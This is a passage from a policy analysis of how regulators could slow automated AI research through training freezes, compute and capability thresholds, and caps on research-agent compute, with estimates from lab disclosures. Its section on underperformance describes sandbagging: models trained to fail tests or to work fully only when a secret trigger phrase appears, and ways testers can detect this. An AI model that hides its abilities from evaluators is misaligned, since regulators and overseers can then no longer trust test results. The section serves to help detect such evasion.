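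A regulator could instead give each existing model an allowance for further training, and could base its size on one of two earlier thresholds. California's *SB 1047*, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered a fine-tuned version of a large model separately if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The EU guidelines make an outside company responsible for a model it modifies if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute.

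At 6.5 ECI points per natural-log unit of compute, a third more training compute adds just under 2 points. The real gain could be larger, since OpenAI's record suggests that later training can achieve more per FLOP than pre-training. The allowance would also have to cover all further training combined, because if it applied to each round separately, eight successive increases of just under a third would multiply a model's training compute by almost ten.

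### Distillation

Developers can also transfer ability from one model to another through distillation, in which a smaller "student" model trains on text produced by a strong "teacher" model. The student can come close to the teacher's ability with far less training, so the compute used to train it is a poor measure of what it can do. The original RAISE Act covered distilled models when the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute, as Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) explains, but the amended act no longer covers them.

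Suppose a teacher model with one trillion parameters, trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, generates 5 trillion tokens, and a student model with 100 billion parameters trains on them. Training the student takes 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Generating the text takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 10^25 FLOP. Going by their wording, the two state laws would probably count only the student's training, which is well below the lowest legal threshold. The EU guidelines add the compute used to generate the text if the text stays private, for a total of 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold. Aguirre also adds the teacher's training, for a total of 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP, which is more than twice the highest legal threshold.

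Aguirre's count would cover every student of a frontier model, including cheap ones that are weaker than models already in use. A student that only imitates an existing model is not a successor, so a freeze could allow ordinary distillation. Distillation becomes dangerous when the teacher runs for much longer on each problem than the student will, as in AlphaGo Zero's training, or when the teacher is a secret model stronger than any the developer has declared.

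The exemptions for experiments may not cover automated research. The Commission leaves out compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", and Aguirre leaves out trial models that people reject. If a research agent runs a thousand experiments and chooses the training method itself, no person learns the lessons or rejects the trial models. Read literally, neither exemption then applies, and the experiments count toward the final run's total. Because final runs take only a small share of research compute, this could multiply the total several times. A regulator would have to decide whether to count such experiments before the freeze begins.

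### Keeping the threshold up to date

Rising algorithmic efficiency would soon weaken even the treaty's low limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that two fairly strong open models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. If efficiency triples every year, a run at the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP would match them within about a year and a half.

For this reason a freeze threshold has to fall over time, and Aguirre would let an international agency lower it. Reporting laws face pressure to raise their thresholds, because they are supposed to cover only the most advanced models, and ordinary models cross the line as developers buy more chips. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold within months. The Commission can change that threshold,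 which dates from 2023, without a new law. Experts and EU governments had urged it to update the number, but it had not committed to doing so. In California, a state department must review the definition of a frontier model every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. A regulator that used one of these thresholds for a freeze would therefore probably start with a number that was too high and likely to rise.

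### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold limits what a model can do, for example its ECI score or its success rate on a set of research tasks. It applies however the developer made the model, so it covers improvements from better algorithms, distillation and training runs split into parts. It also covers gains from better scaffolds if the testers use good tools. The EU already combines compute and capability thresholds. Its legal category is models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and training compute above 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that a model belongs in that category. A provider can argue that a model above the compute threshold falls short of the most advanced, and the Commission can add a model below it that has equivalent capabilities or impact.

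Nobody can test a model before its training begins, so a freeze triggered by a model's test results cannot prevent that training run from starting. Developers can test intermediate versions, but some abilities appear only after fine-tuning or once someone builds the right tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI already had a model to test by then, so a freeze triggered by that result could have stopped further training and use, but someone could still have stolen the existing weights.

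Forecasts of test results can give an earlier warning. When a provider contests its classification, the Commission asks for achieved or forecast test results, and the forecasts can be based on how scores rose in smaller runs. But the developer makes these forecasts itself, and they miss whatever the tests miss. Al Ramiah and colleagues would use capability tests only to adjust a compute threshold, and they call for a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

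OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed perplexity as a shared measure for pacing AI development. It shows how well a model predicts text it did not see in training, and developers can follow it while pre-training is under way. If the model gives the correct token a probability of p at each of n positions, then:

log-perplexity = −(1/n) × Σ ln p

Lower values are better. At a value of 0.76, the model gives the correct token a probability of about 47 percent (as a geometric mean). Pachocki reports that OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at around this level, and he expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. That would be a rise to only about 50 percent, so a limit on perplexity would need very precise measurement. As thezvi notes, it is unclear how much of the jump in mathematics was caused by lower perplexity, since other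 parts of the models were improving at the same time.

A regulator could order a developer to stop pre-training when the model reaches a set value. Unlike a FLOP limit, this would account for better pre-training methods, but it would miss everything that later training adds.

Comparisons between companies are difficult too, because developers use different tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens. Microsoft could report a directly comparable value of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model because it uses OpenAI's tokenizer and had access to OpenAI's test text. Measuring the error per byte of text would remove the tokenizer problem, but companies would still need a common test set. OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. thezvi reports that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the published curve is partly an artifact of measurement.

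### Making a model underperform

A limit on test scores gives developers a reason to make their models score badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The simplest way is to give the testers an early version of the model, or one that has not finished its later training. A developer could also train the model to fail on questions that resemble the test, or to work at full strength only when the prompt contains a secret phrase. The developer could then include the phrase in its own research agents' prompts, while the regulator, testing without it, would measure much weaker performance.

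Perplexity is even easier to manipulate. A developer can worsen it by making all of the model's predictions less confident by the same rule, without changing the model's first choice of token.

Crude sandbagging can push a model's score below chance. On 200 four-option multiple-choice questions, a model that guesses at random gets about 50 right, with a standard deviation of about 6. If a model gets only 30 right, it almost certainly recognizes many of the correct answers and avoids them. A careful developer would aim for the score of a genuinely weaker model, so testers should also look at which questions the model fails. A weaker model tends to fail the hard ones, while a model trained to fail may miss easy and hard questions alike.

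Testers who have the weights can also fine-tune the model on a few correct solutions and test it again. Learning a difficult skill normally takes a lot of data, so a large jump after a few examples suggests that the ability was already there. They can also make small random changes to the weights. This usually lowers a model's score, but it might raise the score if it disrupts the trained failure before it damages the underlying skill. Before measuring perplexity, they can adjust the model's confidence to the level that gives the best result. If none of these attempts improves the score, the model may be weak, or the developer may have hidden the ability too well to find.

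Training records provide another check. If they show that a developer used ten times more compute than before, but the new model scores no better, the regulator has reason to investigate. Testers would also need to compare a digital fingerprint of the weights they tested with that of the weights the developer's research agents use. Otherwise the developer could pass the test with one model and do its research with another.

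### What outsiders can know today

The public can carry out almost none of these checks. California requires developers to report a model's release date, languages and intended uses when they release it, and large developers must also summarize their risk assessments. It does not require them to report training compute, and neither does New York, which copied California's requirements. EU providers must report a model's compute to two significant figures, but to the Commission, not to the public.

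These rules also reveal little about models that stay inside a company, where a successor would do the most to speed up AI research. California requires public reports only when a model is released, and the EU's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. California also requires large developers to send it summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, but the summaries are confidential.

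OpenAI and Microsoft have published perplexity figures, but Anthropic and Google had not by late November 2026. According to thezvi, securities law may have kept Anthropic from publishing until mid-December because it had recently sold shares to the public.

Epoch AI has few independent estimates of training compute for frontier models released since 2024, and Scher and colleagues found confident estimates for only some of the notable models they compared, because developers publish too little data. Even a detailed estimate can leave a wide range. At 40 percent utilization, the chip numbers and training times that Epoch AI assumed for GPT-4.5 give between 1.2 × 10^26 and 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP. An outsider could conclude that the run probably passed 10^26 FLOP, but with a range this wide could not tell whether OpenAI's next run was twice as large or half the size.

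## What a cap on research agents stops and what continues

A cap on agent compute limits how much research a developer's models can do. It applies to whatever models the developer already has, so unlike a training freeze, it doesn't need a threshold that separates successors from weaker models. But training continues, and each new model can do more research with the same compute. A cap that slows research sharply at first may therefore have little effect a year later.

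### How agents' labor enters the loop

Cunningham and colleagues measure the work of research agents as a quantity multiplied by a quality factor:

N = K × C^γ

N is effective AI labor, K is the inference compute the agents use, and C is the capability of the model they run on, defined as the exponential of its ECI score. Doubling K doubles N, because it allows twice as many agents or lets the same agents work twice as long. The exponent γ (gamma) determines how much a better model adds, with each additional ECI point multiplying N by e^γ. At γ = 0.2, one point raises N as much as 22 percent more inference compute would.

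A cap limits K. Its effect on the loop depends on how much agents matter to research as a whole, which the authors infer from spending. Suppose another dollar spent on agents brings more research than another dollar spent on experiments. The developer then gains by moving money to agents until the two are equal. Once no such shift pays, an input's share of spending equals its elasticity. If agents take 10 percent of research spending, one percent more effective AI labor raises research effort by 0.1 percent. Multiplying the elasticities gives the strength of the loop at this point:

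ε(R, C) = γ × s

One more ECI point raises research effort by roughly γ times the agents' share of research spending, and the available estimates of γ run from 0.15 to 0.3. If agents have a 10 percent share, one more point would raise research effort by only 1.5 to 3 percent, while a self-sustaining acceleration needs 15 percent. To reach 15 percent, agents would have to take half of research spending at the higher γ and practically all of it at the lower.

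The formula also gives much less than the 9 percent per point in Cunningham and colleagues' rough calculation from engineers' reports. The engineers may overstate their gains, agents may account for much more than 10 percent of spending, or γ may be higher for research agents than for the older systems behind the estimates.

### The case for capping agents

A cap on the compute of research agents directly limits the size of the automated workforce, which a developer could otherwise expand much faster than it can hire people. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's inference compute could generate about 10^13 tokens a day. On one benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. If agents reached expert level without using more tokens than this, the company could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of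 ten, whereas frontier companies now employ thousands.

A cap on research agents leaves most of the developer's other work alone. People can continue their own research, including safety research, and customers keep their access. The developer can still train and sell new models. Unlike a training freeze, a cap also covers improvements that need no new training. If agents think ten times as long about each task, each task uses ten times as much of the permitted compute.

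A government could introduce a cap on research agents while they still do little of the research and developers have little to lose. The cap would then restrict research more as agents took over more of the work. Chan and colleagues propose a related emergency measure, in which governments work with data center operators and AI companies on ways to pause specific AI research workloads.

Their workforce estimate also shows how low a cap might have to be. Capping research agents at 1 percent of OpenAI's inference compute would still allow the equivalent of 200,000 expert researchers, many times the company's human staff.

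A cap does not affect the growth that comes from selling better models. Cunningham and colleagues describe an economic loop in which better models bring in revenue, which pays for more training compute, which produces still better models. This loop needs no new algorithms or research agents. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to be slower than the research loop, and outside investment still pays for much of developers' spending. A training freeze would interrupt the economic loop, because developers could not use the extra compute to train a better model.

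### How much research a cap removes

The immediate effect depends on how well people and experiments can replace the missing agents. The following formula gives research effort after a cut, relative to its level before:

R = [s × k^ρ + (1 − s)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here k is the share of agents' compute that remains and σ is the elasticity of substitution between agents and all other research inputs. The formula holds those other inputs fixed. If a regulator cuts agents' compute by 90 percent (k = 0.1), research effort falls by these amounts:

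| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Agents at 10% of research spending | Agents at 50% | Agents at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | 9% | 45% | 81% |
| 2.58 | 12% | 54% | 84% |
| 1 | 21% | 68% | 87% |
| 0.61 | 36% | 79% | 89% |
| Strict complements (0) | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The figures are illustrative, since nobody outside the companies knows the agents' share and nobody has measured σ for research agents. If the inputs are perfect substitutes, the developer loses only what the missing agents contributed, which is 9 percent of the total. If they are strict complements, each hour of agent work requires a fixed amount of human work and experiments, so nine tenths of the staff and experiment chips are left idle.

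Tadepalli's central estimate for how well research tasks replace one another is 0.61. The model also allows people to take back tasks from agents. Suppose AI can do half of the tasks and agents supply as much labor as the human staff. Cutting the agents' compute by 90 percent then reduces research output from 2.0 to 1.1 times what people would produce alone. The fall is limited to 45 percent because people take over some of the agents' tasks.

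If agents instead supply a hundred times as much labor as people, the same cut reduces output only from 5.5 to 4.3 times the human-only level. The tasks that only people can do already limited output, so most of the extra agents added little. When AI can do 90 percent of the tasks, the cut reduces output from 68 to 11 times the human-only level. This supports the claim that a cap removes more as automation advances, though research under the cap is still much faster than it would be without agents.

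A cap always slows research, but it doesn't always reduce the loop's formal strength, which depends on how much research effort rises when agents get one percent better. With agents at 10 percent of spending, the rise is initially 0.1 percent. After a 90 percent cut, it depends on σ, which measures how easily other inputs can replace agents. The rise falls to 0.03 percent if σ is 2.58, stays the same if σ is 1, and grows to 0.33 percent if σ is 0.61. When other inputs cannot easily replace agents, a shortage of agents holds back all research, so improving them becomes more valuable. Research starts from a lower level after the cut, but each new model recovers more of the lost effort. The agents' share of spending no longer shows their importance, because the developer would spend more on them if the cap allowed it.

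### Evidence on substitution

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives the first empirical estimate of how well labor and research compute substitute for each other at frontier AI companies. The estimate uses 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Labor here means human staff, because Whitfill and Wu assume AI contributed no research labor before 2025.

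Their method compares relative prices with relative use. If w is the average wage, r the price of compute, E research compute and L the number of employees, then:

ln(E/L) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

Suppose wages double relative to the price of compute. If companies respond by using four times as much compute per employee, σ is 2. If they keep compute per employee the same, σ is 0. Whitfill and Wu took staff numbers from a business database and compute prices from the cost of renting chips. They had wage totals from financial statements only for DeepMind and for OpenAI's early years, and filled the gaps with data from sources such as job postings and salary websites.

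This first model gives an elasticity of 2.58, which makes labor and compute strong substitutes. Researchers with fewer chips could, for example, design their experiments more carefully or choose better ones.

The second model assumes that useful experiments have to grow with the largest training runs, because a method that works in a small AI model may fail in a large one. It therefore replaces research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, calculated as research compute divided by training compute. The estimated elasticity of substitution between labor and these experiments is −0.10. The elasticity can't be negative in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would make the two strict complements.

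The two models imply different explanations for the same history. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff, and companies used far more of it per employee, which looks like substitution of compute for staff. But training runs also grew so much that the cost of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, and companies still devoted a growing share of their spending to compute. If research needs near-frontier experiments, companies kept paying for them as they became more expensive because staff could not replace them.

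The second result partly follows from how Whitfill and Wu built their data. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The number of near-frontier experiments in the data therefore never changes, whatever their price, and an input whose quantity doesn't respond to its price looks hard to replace. They warn that this could make the estimate badly wrong.

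The first model has problems too. If it were correct, adding training compute to the calculation should not have changed the elasticity, but the elasticity changed drastically. Calculating compute prices another way lowered the first model's elasticity from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly on the side of complements. In the other checks it stayed between about 1.5 and 2.8, while the second model's estimate never rose far above zero.

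Both estimates are relevant to whether a developer could make up for lost agent labor by running more experiments, and to whether an acceleration is likely in the first place. They don't measure how well people can replace agents. In Whitfill and Wu's theory, once AI can fully replace human researchers, a runaway acceleration with a fixed supply of chips is plausible only if labor and research compute are substitutes. If they are complements, the shortage of chips for experiments slows progress however many agents there are.

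An acceleration is more plausible if labor and compute are strong substitutes, but an early cap then removes little research while agents' share is still small. The cap can remove a lot of research if labor and compute are strong complements, although a shortage of experiment compute might have prevented the acceleration anyway. The difference matters less once agents account for most research spending, because in the illustration a 90 percent cut then removes at least 81 percent of research effort at any elasticity.

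### How better models erode a fixed cap

If training continues, the quality factor in N = K × C^γ keeps rising while the cap holds K fixed. At 15 ECI points a year, the same compute does about 9 times as much work a year later if γ is 0.15 (e^(0.15 × 15)), and about 90 times as much if γ is 0.3. If a regulator cut the agents' compute by 90 percent, their effective labor would return to its old level in about six to twelve months.

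The cap would slow this somewhat, because less research produces fewer algorithmic improvements. But the usual growth of training compute adds 9 to 10.5 points a year without any help from agents, and that alone would multiply the work done with the permitted compute by about 4 to 23.

These large numbers come mainly from one estimate. *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) estimated that a developer could replace a tenfold increase in training compute with 10 to 100 times more inference compute per task. At 6.5 ECI points per natural-log unit, a tenfold increase in training compute adds 15 points. Gaining those 15 points through inference instead therefore takes 10 to 100 times more inference compute, which gives a γ between 0.15 and 0.3. A year's progress is also about 15 points, so the yearly erosion of 9 to 90 is essentially the 2023 estimate.

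Villalobos and Atkinson based their range on five techniques, including a search through possible moves in the board game Hex and repeated attempts at programming problems. They expected it to apply to most language tasks that do not require specific facts or very concrete skills. None of the systems was a research agent that worked for hours on its own. Cunningham and colleagues call the estimate out of date and note that γ combines two studies that used different tasks and generations of models.

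A later comparison of reasoning models in MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* gives a similar figure. It is based on how many tokens models needed to score 70 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. A model trained with a tenth of the compute needed 1.6 million tokens instead of 111,300, or about 14 times as many. This corresponds to a γ of 0.18, although the ratio in FLOP would be lower if the smaller model needed fewer operations per token. The comparison also uses only one benchmark, and answering exam questions is quite different from doing research.

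For research agents, γ could be higher. According to Epoch AI, the tradeoff between training and inference compute often holds only over a few orders of magnitude. Beyond that range, an older model cannot match a newer one however long it runs. If a new model can do research tasks that the old one could not do at all, a cap weakens faster than the formula suggests.

The 9 to 90 range describes how much agent work a fixed cap allows. Research output would grow by less, because the added agent labor would still have to share the same experiment compute and human staff.

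### Cheaper inference and the choice of unit

A cap also weakens as inference comes to need less compute. But multiplying the 3.2-fold yearly saving in inference compute by 9 to 90 would count some gains twice, because part of the saving probably comes from better models, which the quality factor already covers.

Chan and colleagues cite a study of prices that combines all these gains. It found that the price of reaching a given capability fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the capability. Prices also reflect cheaper hardware, so the upper end overstates how quickly a cap set in FLOP would become less effective.

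The effect of more efficient inference on a cap depends on what the cap counts. A cap on the operations agents actually perform weakens when developers switch to models with fewer active parameters (those used for each token), which need fewer operations per token. Faster kernels do not weaken it, because they perform the same operations in less time.

A regulator that cannot observe the operations might estimate them from the number of chips and their rated speed. Software that gets more work out of each chip then loosens the cap. The improvements to kernels and the draft model that OpenAI credits to GPT-5.6 Sol would raise the output of the permitted chips by up to 1.4 times. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of rated compute could therefore support nearly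 1.8 times as much agent work as a year before.

A cap measured in tokens avoids this problem, because it allows the same number of tokens however cheap they become. But it gives developers a reason to use larger models. Under the same token limit, a model with one trillion active parameters can use ten times as much compute as one with 100 billion. A developer could also switch to a tokenizer that puts more text into each token.

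A cap set as a share of a developer's total compute would apply the same rule to developers of different sizes, but it would allow more agent compute every time a developer bought chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. At that pace, a cap of 5 percent would permit about four times as much agent compute after a year, even before any improvement in the models.

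| Unit of the cap | What loosens it | Agent work permitted after a year of normal training |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP performed | Better models, fewer operations per token | 9 to 90 times as much |
| Tokens | Better models, more computation per token | About 14 times as much, going by GPQA Diamond |
| Share of the developer's compute | Better models, more chips | 38 to 360 times as much |

The table assumes 15 ECI points of progress and, in the last row, a fourfold increase in the developer's compute. A regulator could limit both FLOP and tokens, so that developers couldn't easily get around the cap by using larger models or models that use less compute per token.

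Either limit would still have to fall as models improved. To keep effective labor constant, the regulator would have to lower permitted FLOP by 14 percent for each point models gained on ECI if γ is 0.15, and by 26 percent if it is 0.3. If the regulator assumed 0.15 and the true value was 0.3, effective labor would still grow ninefold in a year. Requiring agents to run on older models would hold the quality factor down directly, but it would restrict the choice of model as well as the amount of compute.

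### Combining a cap with a training freeze

A training freeze removes the main reason the cap weakens over time. The underlying model's capability stays about the same, so C^γ grows only through better tools and scaffolds. More efficient inference can still weaken a cap set in FLOP, but probably by less than the usual factor of 3.2 a year, since developers could not train new models above the threshold.

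The cap also limits how much work agents can do during the freeze. Under a freeze alone, more chips and more efficient inference could give agents about ten times as much effective inference compute after a year. A fixed cap in FLOP stops new chips from adding agents, but more efficient inference can still add them. A cap in tokens stops both, so it interrupts the loop in which agents make inference more efficient and the savings are used to run more agents.

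A cap also slows the build-up of stored progress. If training efficiency would triple during a one-year freeze without a cap, the developer would store about 7.1 ECI points. The following estimates assume, for illustration, that the rate of discovery falls in proportion to research effort. If agents account for 10 percent of research spending, a 90 percent cut in their compute reduces the stored gain to 6.5 points when agents and other research inputs are perfect substitutes, 5.6 when the elasticity of substitution is 1, and 0.7 when they are strict complements. If agents account for half of spending and the elasticity is 0.61, the same cut reduces the gain to 1.5 points. The reduction would be smaller if agents working in parallel often duplicate one another's work, because the missing agents would have contributed less.

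The cap does not affect the chips that accumulate during the freeze, which can add almost 8 points to the first run afterward. With agents at 10 percent of spending and an elasticity of 1, the total jump therefore shrinks only from about 15 points to about 13. To make the jump much smaller, a regulator would also have to limit the size of the first training runs after the freeze.

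## Measuring what research agents consume

To enforce a cap on what research agents consume, a regulator has to choose a unit of measurement and decide which of a developer's agents are doing research. The unit matters because an improved model can do the same research with fewer tokens, fewer chips or less money, and these rarely fall by the same proportion.

### What each unit records

The table tracks a fixed amount of research through two changes. In one, better software lets the same model run on fewer chips. In the other, a new model of the same size does the work with half as many tokens.

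| Unit | What it records | Same model on fewer chips | New model with half the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Text the agents read and write | No change | Halves |
| FLOP | Arithmetic the chips perform | No change | Roughly halves |
| Chip-hours | Time the agents occupy chips | Falls | Roughly halves |
| Dollars at list price | Tokens times the public price | No change until the developer cuts its prices | Halves if prices stay the same |
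| Agent-workdays | Time the agents run | Falls only if text comes out faster | Falls, except for time spent waiting on experiments |
| Share of research compute | Agents' part of the total | Falls | Falls |

Real upgrades combine several such changes. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) compares the company's mid-priced model, Terra, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on an independent index of coding agents. Terra scored about as well with half as many output tokens, in a third of the time and at a quarter of the estimated cost. A developer that switched its agents from Fable 5 to Terra could run twice as many of these tasks under a cap on output tokens, three times as many under a cap on agent-workdays and four times as many under a cap in dollars.

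Tokens also differ in how much computation they need. An agent rereads its instructions, files and earlier steps each time it acts, and developers cache the results of earlier reading so that the model doesn't have to process the same text again. OpenAI's prices for GPT-5.6 Sol reflect this difference: $30 for a million output tokens, $5 for a million tokens of new input and $0.50 for a million tokens of cached input. A regulator that counted all tokens equally could end up mostly measuring how much text agents reread.

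Chip-hours are easier to check against a data center's records, but a new chip does more work in an hour than an old one. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used about 700,000 "A100e" hours, meaning the equivalent time on Nvidia's older A100 chip, on automated attacks to find weaknesses in the model. An A100 has a peak speed of about 3.1 × 10^14 FLOP per second, so at 40 percent utilization, 700,000 hours come to about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, or 0.3 percent of a 10^26 FLOP training run.

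Agent-workdays are easy to picture, but a day an agent spends waiting for a test to finish counts the same as one it spends writing code. Subagents, which an agent starts to handle parts of its task, also complicate the count. GPT-5.6's "ultra" setting runs four agents in parallel by default, so an hour of it could count as one agent-hour or four. OpenAI timed only the main agent in its benchmark results.

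Agents' share of research compute can rise without any change in what the agents do. Suppose agents use 5 of a developer's 100 units of research compute, and their share is capped at 5 percent. If the developer moves 20 of the other units to serving customers, the agents' share rises to 6.25 percent, which breaches the cap.

### From dollars to FLOP

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the most detailed public figures on what research agents consume, mostly in dollars. By mid-August 2026, the median member of OpenAI's research organization used more than $600 of inference a day at list prices, and a member at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000.

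To convert these amounts to FLOP, suppose the agents run on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model uses 100 billion parameters per token, and a third of the bill goes to each kind of token. New input costs $6.25 per million tokens here instead of $5 because OpenAI charges extra for saving text to the cache.

| Part of the $600 | Price per million tokens | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Output, $200 | $30 | 6.7 million |
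| New input, $200 | $6.25 | 32 million |
| Cached input, $200 | $0.50 | 400 million |

The model has to process the output and the new input in full, which is about 39 million tokens. At two operations per parameter per token:

39 × 10^6 tokens × 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token ≈ 8 × 10^18 FLOP

This leaves out the smaller amount of compute that cached text still requires. A training run of 10^26 FLOP uses as much compute as about 13 million such days of work.

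The median is a poor guide to the total because a few people use far more than the rest. The 40 percent of staff between the median and the 90th percentile use at least $600 each, and the top tenth use at least $7,000 each, so the average across all staff is at least $940. If use follows a lognormal distribution, which is common when a few people account for much of a total, the two published figures imply an average of about $3,800. A research organization of 1,000 people would then use about 5 × 10^22 FLOP a day. The example cluster of 100,000 chips could perform that much computation in 20 minutes, and the agents would need more than five years to reach 10^26 FLOP.

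An estimate based on chip prices is much higher. At $2 an hour, $3.8 million a day would rent 1.9 million H100-hours. At 40 percent utilization, these chips would perform 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP a day and reach 10^26 in 37 days. This estimate is probably far too high, since it assumes that OpenAI's list price only just covers the cost of the chips, and generating text usually uses less of a chip's speed than training does. The low estimate could also be far off, because OpenAI does not publish the size of its models. With one trillion active parameters, the agents would reach 10^26 in about seven months.

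The estimates differ by a factor of more than 50. A regulator that knew only the dollar figures could not tell whether a year of agents' work used a fifth as much compute as a frontier training run or ten times as much.

Dollars are more useful for comparing agents with the rest of a developer's budget. OpenAI's planned compute spending of $50 billion for 2026 comes to $137 million a day. If the research organization had 2,000 members and half of that money went to research, agents would use about 11 percent of research compute, close to the 10 percent used to illustrate a cap. The headcount and the research share are both guesses, and the list price overstates what OpenAI's own use costs it.

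### What the laboratories disclose

In July 2026, OpenAI reported that internal coding inference's share of its research compute had grown 100-fold in six months, but it did not give the share at the start or the end. The share must have started at 1 percent or less, since it can't exceed 100 percent, but it could have grown from 0.01 to 1 percent or from 0.5 to 50 percent. Cutting the agents' compute by 90 percent would remove about 1 percent of research compute in the first case and 45 percent in the second.

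OpenAI also said its internal agentic token use had grown about 22-fold over the same period. If both numbers covered the same work, and total research compute did not shrink, each token would have needed at least 4.5 times as much compute as before. The numbers probably cover different groups, since OpenAI mentions sales, marketing and finance teams alongside research. Between November 2025 and June 2026, median output token use among active users rose 56-fold in OpenAI's research department, 27-fold in engineering and 13-fold in legal, according to figures from its economic research team reported by the newsletter Latent Space.

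Use then rose even faster. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending climbs from almost nothing in February to about $150 in June, stays near that level into July, and then reaches about $600 by late August. His best guess is that employees had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, part of the rise could reflect a different price per token, which spending figures alone can't distinguish from heavier use.

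OpenAI reports 3.1 agent-workdays, of eight hours each, for every human workday. That is about 25 hours, or roughly one agent running around the clock for each person at work. Before June 2026, agents ran for fewer total hours than the staff worked. OpenAI says its data cover "most, but not all" use of coding agents. It also counts everyone in the research organization as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

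Anthropic published its own figures in September 2026. In *AI is now building AI*, Raj reports that about 30,000 agents at a time were doing research and engineering on the company's most-used internal platform. Over 24 hours, that would be 90,000 agent-workdays. At OpenAI's ratio of 3.1 to 1, that would correspond to about 29,000 people at work, whereas frontier companies employ thousands of researchers. Anthropic may use agents much more heavily, or it may count subagents and waiting agents that OpenAI's running time excludes. Without a shared definition, a cap in agent-workdays could be strict for one company and loose for the other.

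Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures how much of the work AI does, on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August, Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI R&D work, up from less than 1 percent in February, and more than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above. None of the measured areas had reached AL5.

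According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal work records. The index therefore doesn't measure compute, and the 26 percent of work that Claude leads could use much more or less than 26 percent of the agents' tokens. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI systems to rate AI-generated work carries risk.

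Anthropic estimates that in a sample week in July, safety work took about 6 percent of all the compute used for AI R&D and about 12 percent of the compute used for AI-driven R&D. Anthropic did not publish the share of all R&D compute that went to AI-driven R&D, but if the total includes AI-driven R&D, that share was at most about half. If the share was x, safety work within AI-driven R&D took 0.12x of all R&D compute, which can't be more than the 0.06 that safety work took overall. The true share could be far smaller, and Anthropic describes its percentages as conservative. AI-driven R&D may also include experiments that agents launch, which an agent-compute cap would not cover.

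Cunningham and colleagues found no data on agents' share of research spending. They ask companies to publish the fractions of R&D spending that go to people, data, experiments and inference, which they list among the most important unknowns that such disclosure could resolve. Anthropic's safety percentages suggest that it already tracks its compute in enough detail to supply some of these figures.

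Outsiders may soon be able to check more of Anthropic's figures. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that the company plans to give evaluators from several outside organizations access to its data and systems comparable to that of employees. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) objects that such metrics in general do not settle how much automation is too much. Its review of company reporting found that Anthropic had proposed no threshold at which its numbers would trigger limits.

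### Deciding what counts as research

Nearly 98 percent of OpenAI's employees use Codex, the company's coding agent, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots to Codex*. A regulator therefore can't tell research from other work by checking who uses the software. Counting all of the research department's agent use would be simple, but it would include office work and miss the work of a product engineer who speeds up training code.

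In June 2026 Epoch AI published a taxonomy that sorts AI R&D by task. Its authors named it after O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations, as Envisioning explains in a summary. Epoch AI considers O*NET itself too vague for tracking automation. The first task it lists for computer scientists is to analyze problems and develop solutions that involve hardware or software, which could describe almost anything they do. The new taxonomy has six phases:

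- Decide: what to work on and where to put resources
- Design: research ideas and engineering specifications
- Build: code and datasets
- Run: training and evaluation runs, hardware and serving
- Analyze: experiments, models and outside work
- Communicate: findings, feedback and decisions

OpenAI classified the tokens of its researchers' coding agents by these phases. In January, code for research and infrastructure was the largest category. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs, while high-level planning still made up a minimal fraction of output tokens. Planning can still matter, because an agent can recommend one training method over another in a few hundred words, and that recommendation may affect progress more than millions of tokens of debugging.

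The phases describe what an agent does, but a cap also depends on what the work is for:

| Agent's job | Phase | Difficulty for a cap |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes a bug in a training system | Build | None, since this is plainly AI research |
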